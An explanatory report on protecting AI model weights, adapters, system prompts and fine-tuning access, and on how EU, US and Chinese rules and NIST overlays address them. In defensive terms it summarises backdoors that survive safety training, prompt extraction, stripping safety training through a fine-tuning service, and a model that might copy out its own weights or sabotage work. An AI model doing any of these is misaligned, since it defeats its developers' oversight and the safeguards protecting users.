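# Security controls for AI model weights, system prompts and fine-tuning access, and why no standard list of them exists

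## What has to be protected, and from what

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large file of numbers and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. Whoever holds both can run the model. Most users hold neither. They send text to a company that runs the model on its own machines and sends text back. Like any other company, it has to secure its servers, networks and passwords. It also has to secure the file of numbers, the standing instructions that steer the model in a given product, and the ability to retrain the model. An outsider, or an employee with too many access rights, could steal the file, replace it, secretly alter it or retrain the model to behave differently. Some laws now require companies to prevent this, but mostly let them choose how.

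### Weights, adapters, system prompts and fine-tuning access

A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that a program adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. RAND, an American research organisation, defined them in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Nobody can read facts or rules directly from the weights file, but the file and the code that runs it together produce everything the model can do. The weights are also the product of most of the developer's spending on data, computing and research, which is why RAND called them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work.

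Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data, such as a law firm's contracts. It produces either a complete new set of weights or an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the host loads on top of the unchanged base model. With adapters, one copy of the base model can serve many customers who each want a different variant.

A system prompt is ordinary text that a product's operator places before every user's input. It might set the tone, list forbidden subjects and describe the tools the model may use. Fine-tuning access is permission to start a training run on a model, supply the data and put the result into use. It has no file of its own and usually takes the form of an account or an access key.

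### One request through a hosted model

Suppose a customer asks her bank's assistant, which runs on a hosted model, whether she may repay her mortgage early. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of service into five layers, and her question involves all of them.

The bank's software first combines the system prompt (say, a page with the instruction to quote fees only from the current price list), the price list, the earlier conversation and the customer's question, in that order, and sends them to the host as a single text. There, an interface checks the bank's access key, limits the number of requests and counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) for billing. A serving program then groups the question with requests from other customers and passes the batch to specialised chips, whose memory already holds the weights and, if the bank has one, its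 adapter. The chips turn the tokens into numbers and use the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The bank's software then shows the answer to the customer or, in some products, turns it into an action such as booking an appointment.

Each asset is exposed at a different point on this route. The weights are held in storage and in the chips' memory, where they ordinarily have to be unencrypted for the calculation. The serving program only reads them to answer questions, so it doesn't need permission to change them. The bank stores the system prompt and sends it to the host with every question. Nothing firmly separates the prompt from other text once it reaches the model because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, current models receive the builder's instructions, the user's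 words and any retrieved documents as tokens in one sequence. Fine-tuning follows a separate path, in which a bank employee with the right account uploads example conversations, and the host runs the training and stores a new adapter alongside the base weights. When the host puts the adapter into service, the assistant's answers change even though nobody has changed the bank's application.

### Who controls which asset

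Three parties are involved in the mortgage question. The model developer trained the model and decided whether to publish its weights. The hosting provider runs the model on its machines and sells access. The application builder, here the bank, writes the system prompt and the surrounding software. Zhou and colleagues treat the first two as a single "provider", which fits a company such as OpenAI that sells access to its own models. When a model's weights are published, the developer and the host can be different companies, because any firm with enough chips can download the weights and become a host.

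| Asset | Developer hosts its own model | Independent host runs a published model | Builder runs a published model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Developer | Host, for its own copy | Builder, for its own copy |
| Adapters | Developer stores them; builder supplies the data | Host stores them; builder supplies the data | Builder |
| System prompt | Builder writes it; developer's machines process it | Builder writes it; host's machines process it | Builder |
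| Fine-tuning access | Developer sets the rules; builder guards its own accounts | Host sets the rules; builder guards its own accounts | Builder |

The shared cells cause most of the difficulty, because a builder can secure its own systems properly and still lose the asset through the other party's. Fireworks AI, an American host of open models, found on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials, but at first detected no access to customers' models or datasets. On 24 October attackers got into its development machines through an outside cloud provider. 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026) reported that by 10 November the company had confirmed that intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, said the second attack took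 tens of thousands of files. One of the affected customers was Notion, which makes note-taking software. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026), the attackers obtained transcripts of Notion users' conversations with its AI, although Notion's own systems were not compromised.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security sorts such losses by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity means that nobody changes it without authority, and availability means that its users can get it when they need it.

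Weights must be kept confidential because anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the developer's filters, limits and logs, and can retrain it. Unauthorised use of a hosted model is a smaller loss. In the spring of 2026, a worker at a contractor of the AI developer Anthropic gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, and shared that access with colleagues. The group had guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. They could query the model, but nothing in that article suggests that they obtained the weights, and Anthropic could still cut off their access.

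A loss of integrity is harder to notice. Someone could train a backdoor into the weights, so that the model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which such backdoors survived standard safety training. Customers may also get altered weights without any attack. In a 2024 audit described in the same survey, researchers tested 31 services from nine commercial hosts of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave outputs whose statistical pattern differed from that of Meta's own weights. A host can cause such a difference by storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. Ransomware threatens availability, and a developer whose only copies are locked has to pay for the training again.

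An adapter can reveal the data it was trained on. For example, a clinic's adapter trained on a few thousand patient letters might reproduce passages from them. Zhou and colleagues judge fine-tuning data to be at greater risk than the original training data because it is small and repetitive. If an intruder swaps the adapter, the model changes but the base file does not, so checking only the base file won't detect the swap. If the adapter goes missing, the application stops or falls back on a base model that lacks the clinic's specialisation.

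A leaked system prompt shows competitors how a product works. If an intruder deletes the line about fees from the bank's prompt, every customer gets the altered assistant from the next question on. If the prompt fails to load, the model may still answer, but without the bank's restrictions, unless the builder has made the application stop in that case.

Fine-tuning access fits the three headings less neatly because it is a permission. Confidentiality covers the access key and the training data it opens. Integrity fails when the wrong person starts a fine-tuning run or supplies the data. Qi and colleagues removed the safety training of OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20, according to a summary by Zhou and colleagues. Even harmless training data weakened the model's safeguards. Availability fails when an intruder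 uses up the account's computing budget, so the builder cannot retrain the model to correct a fault. 林 reported that researchers at Google put the cost of fraudulent use of AI services at up to $100,000 a day.

The three assets therefore have different priorities. For unreleased weights, secrecy comes first, because the developer can restore a damaged file from a good copy and can end an outage but cannot undo a theft. An undetected backdoor is an exception, and arguably as bad as a theft. For system prompts, integrity comes first. Zhou and colleagues report that simple text queries reliably extract prompts, even from commercial products, so secrecy is weak protection. For fine-tuning, the main concern is authorisation, meaning who may start a run, on which model and with what data.

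Published weights are no longer secret, so only their integrity can be protected. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) records that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 26 July 2026, and anyone may copy them. Integrity matters all the more for such weights, since one altered file on a popular download site could reach thousands of hosts and builders. After an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the largest such site, in July 2026, the company checked for tampering with public models and found no evidence of it, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

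### How size decides which safeguards work

The size of a weight file depends on how many parameters the model has and how many bits store each one. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, one trillion parameters take 2 terabytes. Models of this size are in ordinary use. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) lists Kimi K2.5, whose weights are published, at one trillion parameters. Kimi K3 would take 5.6 terabytes at the same precision. Lower precision shrinks the file. According to *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters, takes 51.8 gibibytes (about 56 gigabytes) at 16 bits and 28.8 gibibytes (about 31 gigabytes) at 8 bits.

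Adapters are far smaller than the full model because low-rank adaptation, a common way to make them, trains only a small set of added numbers. A model of about seven billion parameters might have 64 tables of weights that the fine-tuning is to change, each 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. The method leaves each table alone and trains two thin strips, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product the software adds to the table. Together the two strips have 65,536 numbers. At two bytes a number, the strips for all 64 tables take about 8.4 megabytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for the full model. Wider strips and more tables can bring an adapter to hundreds of megabytes. A system prompt of a thousand English words takes about 6 kilobytes.

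Suppose an egress limit, which caps outgoing data, lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the network around the weights. A thief would need 200 days to remove 2 terabytes of weights, or 100 days after halving their precision, which gives the defenders time to notice. The 8.4-megabyte adapter would use less than a thousandth of one day's allowance, and the prompt fits into a single answer from the model. An egress limit can therefore protect large weights but does almost nothing for the smaller assets, which depend on tight control over who can open them.

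*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between weights and research know-how. Weights are discrete files that a company can keep on a few guarded servers and off every laptop, while know-how is compact enough to leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A system prompt is also a file, but it can leak in a similar way to know-how because an employee can photograph it.

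Integrity is easier to check for small assets. Two colleagues can review a prompt for bad lines before it goes live, but nobody can review a trillion weights by eye. Software can compare a weight file with a known fingerprint, but reading 2 terabytes at 2 gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes, which is too long to repeat for every request. The same check on a prompt is almost instant.

### Controls, catalogues, baselines and overlays

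In security, a control is a specific safeguard that an assessor can test. A familiar one is least privilege, the rule that each person and program gets only the access its task requires. Organisations can select controls from a numbered catalogue, and the best-known general one is SP 800-53 from NIST, the American standards institute. It lists least privilege as AC-6, in the access control (AC) family. For a model host, least privilege could mean that the serving program may read the weights but not write to them, that the fine-tuning system may add an adapter but not replace the base model, and that the engineer who maintains the billing software may neither read the weights nor add an adapter.

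Organisations apply a baseline rather than the whole catalogue. A baseline is a set of controls chosen in advance for systems of a given importance, and NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) contains three security baselines, called low, moderate and high. The organisation separately rates the harm that losing confidentiality, integrity and availability would do, and the highest of the three ratings decides the baseline. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online copy of the catalogue, lists AC-6 in the moderate and high baselines but not in the low one.

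This procedure only partly suits models. A server with published weights might rate low on confidentiality and high on integrity, and it would then receive the full high baseline, including the secrecy controls. NIST defends the rule by arguing that a breach of one kind usually leads to the others. The Fireworks case supports this argument. The Russian business magazine Инк reported that an attacker used credentials from the exposed data to publish a malicious extension for Cursor, a programming tool. NIST leaves it to the organisation to correct the baseline through tailoring, which means adding, removing or adjusting controls and recording the reasons.

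An overlay is a ready-made set of such changes for one kind of system or one community. The U.S. Department of Education used one in December 2022 to add AC-6 to its low baseline. Overlays can also fill in blanks in the catalogue. One extension of AC-6 requires people with access to certain security functions to use an ordinary account for their other work, and each organisation must name those functions. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, the version for cloud services sold to the U.S. government, fills the blank with "all security functions".

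AC-6, NIST's least-privilege control, does not mention model weights, so an assessor could find it properly in place on a host's customer database without checking who can copy the model. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls for AI systems, applies least privilege specifically to weights, with a control that restricts access by role and privilege. An overlay for AI could name the assets to be protected throughout NIST's catalogue. It would also need to add controls, because NIST's baselines do not assume insider threats or advanced persistent attackers, the well-resourced groups that stay inside a network for months. NIST advises organisations that face either threat to go beyond the baseline, and a developer with valuable unreleased weights has to plan for both.

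## What the law requires, and where it stops

Statutes in Europe and the United States require developers to protect their most powerful models, and some specifically mention model weights, but they largely let developers choose the safeguards. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists measures for protecting weights in much more detail, but signing it is voluntary. System prompts and fine-tuning access get far less attention than weights.

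### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets different cybersecurity duties for AI systems and AI models. A system is a product that people use, such as software that ranks job applicants, and a model is the component inside it that does the calculating.

Article 15(5) applies to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Quoting mortgage fees would not make a bank's assistant high-risk, but judging whether a customer is creditworthy would. Providers must make high-risk systems "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". They must also take measures, "where appropriate", against the AI-specific attacks the article lists, which include data poisoning (tampering with the training data), model poisoning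 (tampering with pre-trained components), inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

Most of this concerns integrity. An intruder who swaps an adapter or deletes a line from a system prompt changes the system's outputs, so the article covers the effect even though it doesn't mention adapters or system prompts. It is less clear whether the article covers an employee who misuses legitimate access, because an employee is arguably not a third party. The article also contains no testable control, so an assessor could ask what the provider has done about model poisoning but could not fail it merely for having an unsigned model file or no rule that two people must approve a new adapter.

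These duties do not apply yet. For stand-alone systems, they were due to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the legal publication National Law Review. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards as part of the problem.

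The rules will apply to systems already on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amended article does not settle whether a newly fine-tuned model counts as a significant change.

A provider that breaches the high-risk rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower figure, and a 2026 EU amendment extended that relief to somewhat larger firms. The amendment also gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises, among others, systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The office can inspect a company's premises, demand documents and order the company to give access to its system. If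 the company refuses, the office can impose payments for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 binds the providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could do harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. They warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

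The European Union's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (Article 55) covers security in a single clause, which requires providers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not define "adequate" or name any security measures.

Recital 115, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, is more informative. It lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, ways around safety measures, cyberattacks and theft as risks for providers to consider. It also gives security policies, technical solutions and limits on physical and digital access as ways they could secure the "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". But a recital helps courts to interpret a law and creates no duty, and this one only describes what providers could do. To act against a provider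 that left its weights unencrypted, the Commission would have to show that the provider's protection as a whole was inadequate under Article 55.

Article 55(2) sets out how a provider can show that its protection is good enough. The provider can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard (a European standard written at the Commission's request) is published for these duties. After that, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply, as far as the standard covers the duties. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

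Article 55 attaches a presumption of conformity only to harmonised standards, and the Code of Practice is not one. Maiziere (2025), in *EU's AI Code of Practice*, a briefing for the British trade association techUK, nevertheless wrote that adhering to the Code could provide that presumption. According to the Code's third draft, following it would not be conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the Commission can still reject the argument.

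The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The Commission could not enforce them during the first year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide by a non-profit that works on AI risk, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission may request information, demand access to models and order recalls. It may also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's first step, that same month, was to request information on security practices. A company that receives such a request has to work out what "adequate" means in practice. This is particularly hard for a company that has not signed the Code, because it has to explain its own choice of safeguards without an agreed list to point to.

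### The Code of Practice, measure by measure

The European Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. The security provisions are in Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 of its *Safety & Security Chapter*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models.

Under Commitment 6, a company first writes a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the company expects, and take account of what the model can do now and is likely to do later. The company then implements the measures in Appendix 4. It may replace a listed measure with another that meets the same objective, and may phase the measures in as the model becomes more capable. It describes the goal,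 the measures and any substitutions in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on sale. The defences are sufficient if they reduce the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release to a level that is acceptable under criteria the company itself has written and justified.

Appendix 4 contains 25 objectives, each paired with at least one measure. For example, the objective "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters" is paired with a secure internal register of every device and location that holds them. The table below sorts the measures by whether an assessor could check them from the wording alone, without first deciding how much is enough. By that test, 14 are controls and 11 are closer to aims, although a stricter reader might move a few of the 14 to the second group.

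| Part of Appendix 4 | Testable as written | Named, but with the amount, frequency or method left open |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 General security | Multi-factor login, network authentication and separate guest networks; email filtering | Policies on removable media; regular software updates |
| 4.2 Stored and running weights | Register of all copies; alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device; encryption in storage and transit; decryption only into temporary memory; restricted physical access | Hardware-protected computing during use |
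| 4.3 Interfaces that reach the weights | Explicit authorisation of people and software, with multi-factor login and a check at least every six months | Security review of interfaces; output rate limits; a limit on how many people have less protected access |
| 4.4 Insiders | Background checks; training on insider threats; isolated environments for models | Checks of training data for tampering |
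| 4.5 Assurance | A channel for outsiders to report flaws; intrusion detection on all networks and devices; a team that responds to alerts | External reviews; simulated attacks; rewards for finding flaws; integrity tests of staff |

An assessor can test the register of copies, for example, by searching the company's storage for weight files. Any file missing from the register is a failure. The assessor can test the copying alert just as easily, by moving a dummy file to an unmanaged laptop and seeing whether the security team reacts. For encryption, the appendix specifies at least 256-bit security and requires the company to keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip made for that purpose.

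These measures also address a gap in general security catalogues such as NIST's, whose least-privilege control does not mention weights. Appendix 4.3 requires the company to authorise each person and program that has access to the model parameters, so the assessor has to consider the weights.

The open-ended measures leave companies more discretion. Appendix 4.3 lists output rate limiting as an example of how to make theft harder, but gives no figure. A cap of 10 gigabytes a day would make stealing a 2-terabyte model take months, while a cap of 2 terabytes a day would allow it in a day. A company could truthfully report a rate limit in either case. A company must also limit the number of people with less protected access to the weights, but the appendix sets no maximum.

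The objective on external security reviews is weaker still, because it applies only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company initially makes that judgement. A developer with a large security team could argue that it needs no outside reviewer. Theiwords "as appropriate" qualify the provisions on simulated attacks, rewards for finding flaws, and hardware-protected computing, which shields the weights while the chips are using them.

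Most of the measures in 4.2 and 4.3 are meant to stop people from reading or copying the weights, and fewer protect the weights from being altered. Background checks also cover people who can write to the weights, and companies must check training data for signs of tampering, but Appendix 4 does not require them to compare a weight file with a known fingerprint before loading it. An intruder who replaced the file without copying anything could thus get past several of the most specific controls.

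The appendix is more unusual in counting the model itself as an insider. Companies must guard against a model that copies its own weights out of the network or sabotages work, and the listed measure is to run models in isolated environments such as virtual machines. The insider controls in general catalogues were written for people and include measures, such as background checks, that don't work on software.

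Commitment 6 exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model with publicly available weights. This makes sense because a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download, but the exemption covers more models with each strong open release. After Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026, a company with a slightly weaker model could claim the exemption. Article 55 would still require adequate protection if that model posed systemic risk, but the Code would no longer list the controls. The commitment also ends when a developer publishes a model's weights. Published weights no longer need to be kept secret, but they still need protection against tampering, which Commitment 6 does not require.

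The reporting duties are more exact. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of its weights, the company must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Other parts of the chapter create new things to protect. The Model Report describes all security measures, which would be useful to a thief. The AI Office receives it without redactions unless national security law requires them. Companies must also give independent evaluators access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no riskier than one already assessed. The European Commission acknowledges in an appendix that deeper access for evaluators can endanger the model's security, and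 leaves companies to take "appropriate security measures".

### The security level that the final Code left out

An earlier version of the Code, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), set a more definite benchmark. Published on 11 March of that year, it required companies to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". RAND's scale runs from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should withstand the most capable states when they make the theft a top priority. SL3 should stop organised criminals and insiders. The draft accordingly described the attackers as well-resourced and motivated but below the level of a state, and referred to SL4 and SL5 as higher goals for companies.

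The final Code dropped the required level. Each company now specifies which attackers it will defend against, and RAND's report appears only as an example of guidance that a company can compare its measures to in the Model Report. Suppose two developers have equally capable models. The draft would have required both to reach SL3. Under the final text, one could prepare for well-funded criminal groups and the other for opportunistic hackers and careless employees. The second developer would have to justify its choice to the AI Office, but it would not automatically be in breach.

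The list of protected assets also shrank. The third draft covered unreleased weights and "associated assets", meaning anything critical to the model's training, such as training code, training data and algorithmic insights. Commitment 6 in the final Code covers the model and its physical infrastructure. Research know-how is harder to guard than a file, but a competitor who obtains it could save much of the cost of developing a similar model, so a company may still choose to guard it for commercial reasons.

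The AI Act contains little detail on security. It has one broad clause for the most capable models and a list of attacks for high-risk systems. The Code is more specific and includes encryption strengths, review intervals and a register of copies. However, it sets no fixed level of protection, and no company has to sign it.

### State and federal rules in the United States

The American rules closest to Article 55 come from the states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their cybersecurity practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The requirement covers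 the integrity of the weights as well as their secrecy, and it binds developers directly, whereas the EU names weights only in a recital and a voluntary code.

But the developer decides what to put in the framework. If it promises that two people will approve every copy of the weights, and engineers then make copies alone, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the promise. It would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise of "appropriate access controls". Developers may also redact the published version to protect trade secrets or security, so outsiders may not be able to see how specific the promises are.

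California's reporting rule for stolen weights is narrower than the Code's. A developer must report unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or removal, only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer normally has 15 days to report. A theft that injures no one would not trigger this rule, even though the loss cannot be undone.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows a similar model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Audits could make a developer's promises more reliable, but if an auditor checks a company against its own framework, any vagueness in the framework carries over to the audit.

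Section 1513 of the federal defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must set cybersecurity and physical security requirements against risks such as tampering, data poisoning, theft and insider threats. It is supposed to build on existing NIST publications and the department's certification scheme for contractors, and the department had to report its progress to Congress by 16 June 2026. The section does not itself list controls for contractors, who will have to meet the framework once the department writes it into procurement rules and contracts. The framework will not apply to developers that sell nothing to the military.

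In September 2026, the White House reached a voluntary accord with six large technology companies. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An external auditor would go further than the EU Code, which lets a company with enough in-house expertise do without outside security reviews, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

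### China's standard for generative AI services

China's more detailed requirements are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which covers generative AI services offered to the public and took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" marks it as a recommended standard, and it has no penalties of its own. It carries more weight than that label suggests because providers of many such services must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, and the standard describes what that assessment should cover.

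Much of the standard concerns the content of training data and the model's answers. Its clauses on model security call for providers to keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users, audit development frameworks and code for vulnerabilities, and monitor inputs for attacks. After an important update to the model, the provider has to repeat its security assessment. An assessor can test the separation, for example by trying to reach the training machines from a server that handles user requests. Separation also limits what an intruder in the public-facing part of the service can alter. The standard covers theft of the weights less fully than the EU Code does, in keeping with its focus on the answers a service gives the public.

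The table compares the texts that contain a security duty or recommendation of their own.

| Text | Who must comply | Asset | Operative words | Applies from | Maximum penalty | Most concrete measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk systems | The system, its training data and pre-trained components | "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Measures against data and model poisoning |
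| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model and its physical infrastructure | "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | None |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 6 | Companies that sign | Mainly unreleased weights | "appropriate security mitigations" | On signing | None of its own | Register of all copies; 256-bit encryption |
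| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Unreleased weights | "secure unreleased model weights" | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Published description of security practices |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Frontier models, including their weights | Close to California's | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Incident report within 72 hours |
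| U.S. defence act for 2026, Section 1513 | Department of Defense, then its contractors | AI that the department buys | An order to develop a security framework | Once in contracts | None of its own | None until the framework applies |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended for public generative AI services | Training data, model and service | A recommended standard | 1 November 2025 | None of its own | Separate training and inference environments |

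### System prompts and fine-tuning access

The EU Code mentions system prompts mainly as something to disclose. A company must include the system prompt in its Model Report, along with the principles the model should follow and the topics it should refuse. Model evaluators also receive the prompt where it is relevant to their tests. The AI Office must keep trade secrets in these documents confidential, but neither Commitment 6 nor Appendix 4 requires the company to control who may edit the prompt or to record changes. These duties concern the model provider's own prompt, so a bank that writes a prompt for its mortgage assistant does not have to file a Model Report.

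The 2026 amendment to the AI Act comes closer to treating a prompt as a safeguard. From 2 December 2026, it bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban can apply to a general image generator if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble lists "safe prompt design" among the possible safeguards, along with filters and training the model to refuse. The safeguards must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them. A provider that relied on one line in a system prompt would therefore have a legal reason to stop users from overriding it and employees from deleting it, but would still have to work out how to do so.

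The Code treats fine-tuning chiefly as a method of attack. Companies must make their safety measures robust enough to withstand pressure such as "fine-tuning attacks", and must test this in their evaluations. The Code suggests giving access only to vetted users at first as one safeguard. The authorisation rule in Appendix 4.3 comes nearest to a control on fine-tuning access, because the software that runs the training needs access to the weights. But a customer who uploads examples through a web page never handles the weights, so the rule probably does not cover the customer's employees. Appendix 4 does not mention adapters, although they are also made of parameters.

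California's wording has a similar gap. Secretly retraining a stored model and overwriting its weights is plainly an unauthorised modification, but a court might have to decide whether SB 53 also covers using a stolen access key to add an adapter, which leaves the base weights unchanged. A new assessment under China's standard could catch the change if it amounts to an important update, but only after it has been made.

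Qi and colleagues removed the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning service, without stealing anything. If the same method worked on a current model, that would be evidence under the Code that the model's safety measures are too weak. The Code does not specify who may start a fine-tuning run or whether anyone must look at the training data first, so the host decides both.

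## Which lists of controls exist, and what each leaves out

Standards bodies, government agencies and security associations have produced about a dozen lists of security controls for AI. Some are finished, others are only drafts or outlines, and they cover weights, system prompts and fine-tuning unevenly. The two official projects most closely tied to existing rules, NIST's overlays in the United States and a European standard for high-risk systems, are both late. For now, a company choosing its own safeguards has to combine a general security catalogue with one of the finished AI lists and fill the remaining gaps itself.

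### NIST's planned overlays

NIST wrote its general catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, for information systems of every kind. In 2025 it began adapting the catalogue to AI through a series of overlays called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Earlier documents keep the old name. The page lists model weights among the components the overlays will address, along with training data and configuration settings.

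A NIST (2026) outline for a January workshop divides the work into five reports. IR 8605 will explain the method, and the other four will contain the overlays: IR 8605A for predictive AI, IR 8605B for generative AI, IR 8605C for AI developers and IR 8605D for AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited human supervision. The bank with the mortgage assistant would need the report on generative AI, and a company that trains its own large model would need the report for developers. NIST plans to release both after the report on predictive AI.

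The developer volume matters most for weights. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it would build on SP 800-218A, an existing guide to secure software development for generative AI. That guide identifies the security-critical parts of a model, and the overlay would match the catalogue's controls to them. An assessor checking AC-6, the least-privilege control, could then see which model files it applies to. NIST marked this plan "resources pending".

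The schedule has slipped. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the drafts of IR 8605 and IR 8605A to the third quarter, which ended on 30 June 2026, and the final versions of all five reports to 2027. The project page, which NIST updated on 20 October 2026, still offered only the January outline.

The outline assumes that the organisation has rated its AI system as moderate and put NIST's moderate baseline in place, so the overlay can leave out password rules and backups and cover only what AI adds. It may list an extension of a control without the control. A start-up that copied the overlay but had no baseline could therefore test for data theft without having secured the edge of its network.

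NIST's baselines do not assume insider threats or advanced persistent attackers, so the moderate baseline is a low starting point for valuable unreleased weights. NIST asked reviewers of the outline to suggest alternatives and intends to revisit the choice.

To choose the controls, NIST starts from its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It matches each attack with controls from the catalogue, marks those already in the moderate baseline and adapts the selection to a particular use. The predictive volume covers two uses. In one, a model analyses sensor data from machinery, predicts failures and orders maintenance. In the other, a model screens job applicants' résumés and predicts which candidates will succeed. The company may run the model itself or use an outside host.

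In both cases the company keeps updating the model, using actual repairs or the results of interviews and hires. Someone who falsified the hiring records could therefore influence the next version, so the volume is relevant to fine-tuning. It will help much less with system prompts, because a model that scores résumés or predicts failures doesn't ordinarily have one. Software that ranks applicants is also high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so a company that sells it on both continents may eventually need to use NIST's overlay and the European standard together.

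### How far a sample entry gets an assessor

The outline contains 11 sample controls. Five already belong to the moderate baseline, and the overlay would add the other six. An entry can change a control by, for example, rewriting the requirement, filling in a blank or adding explanatory text, called discussion. None of the samples rewrites a requirement, and only one fills in a blank.

| Field | Entry for AC-6, least privilege |
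|---|---|
| In the moderate baseline | Yes |
| Phase of the model's life | Continuous |
| Assumption | The company may manage access to the AI system through its general identity system |
| Change to the requirement | None |
| Blanks filled in | None |
| Discussion | Give users, services, models and pipelines only the rights they need. Consider separate identities for training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents. Restrict service accounts to specific datasets, model artifacts and computing resources |
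| Related attacks | Two codes from NIST's taxonomy |

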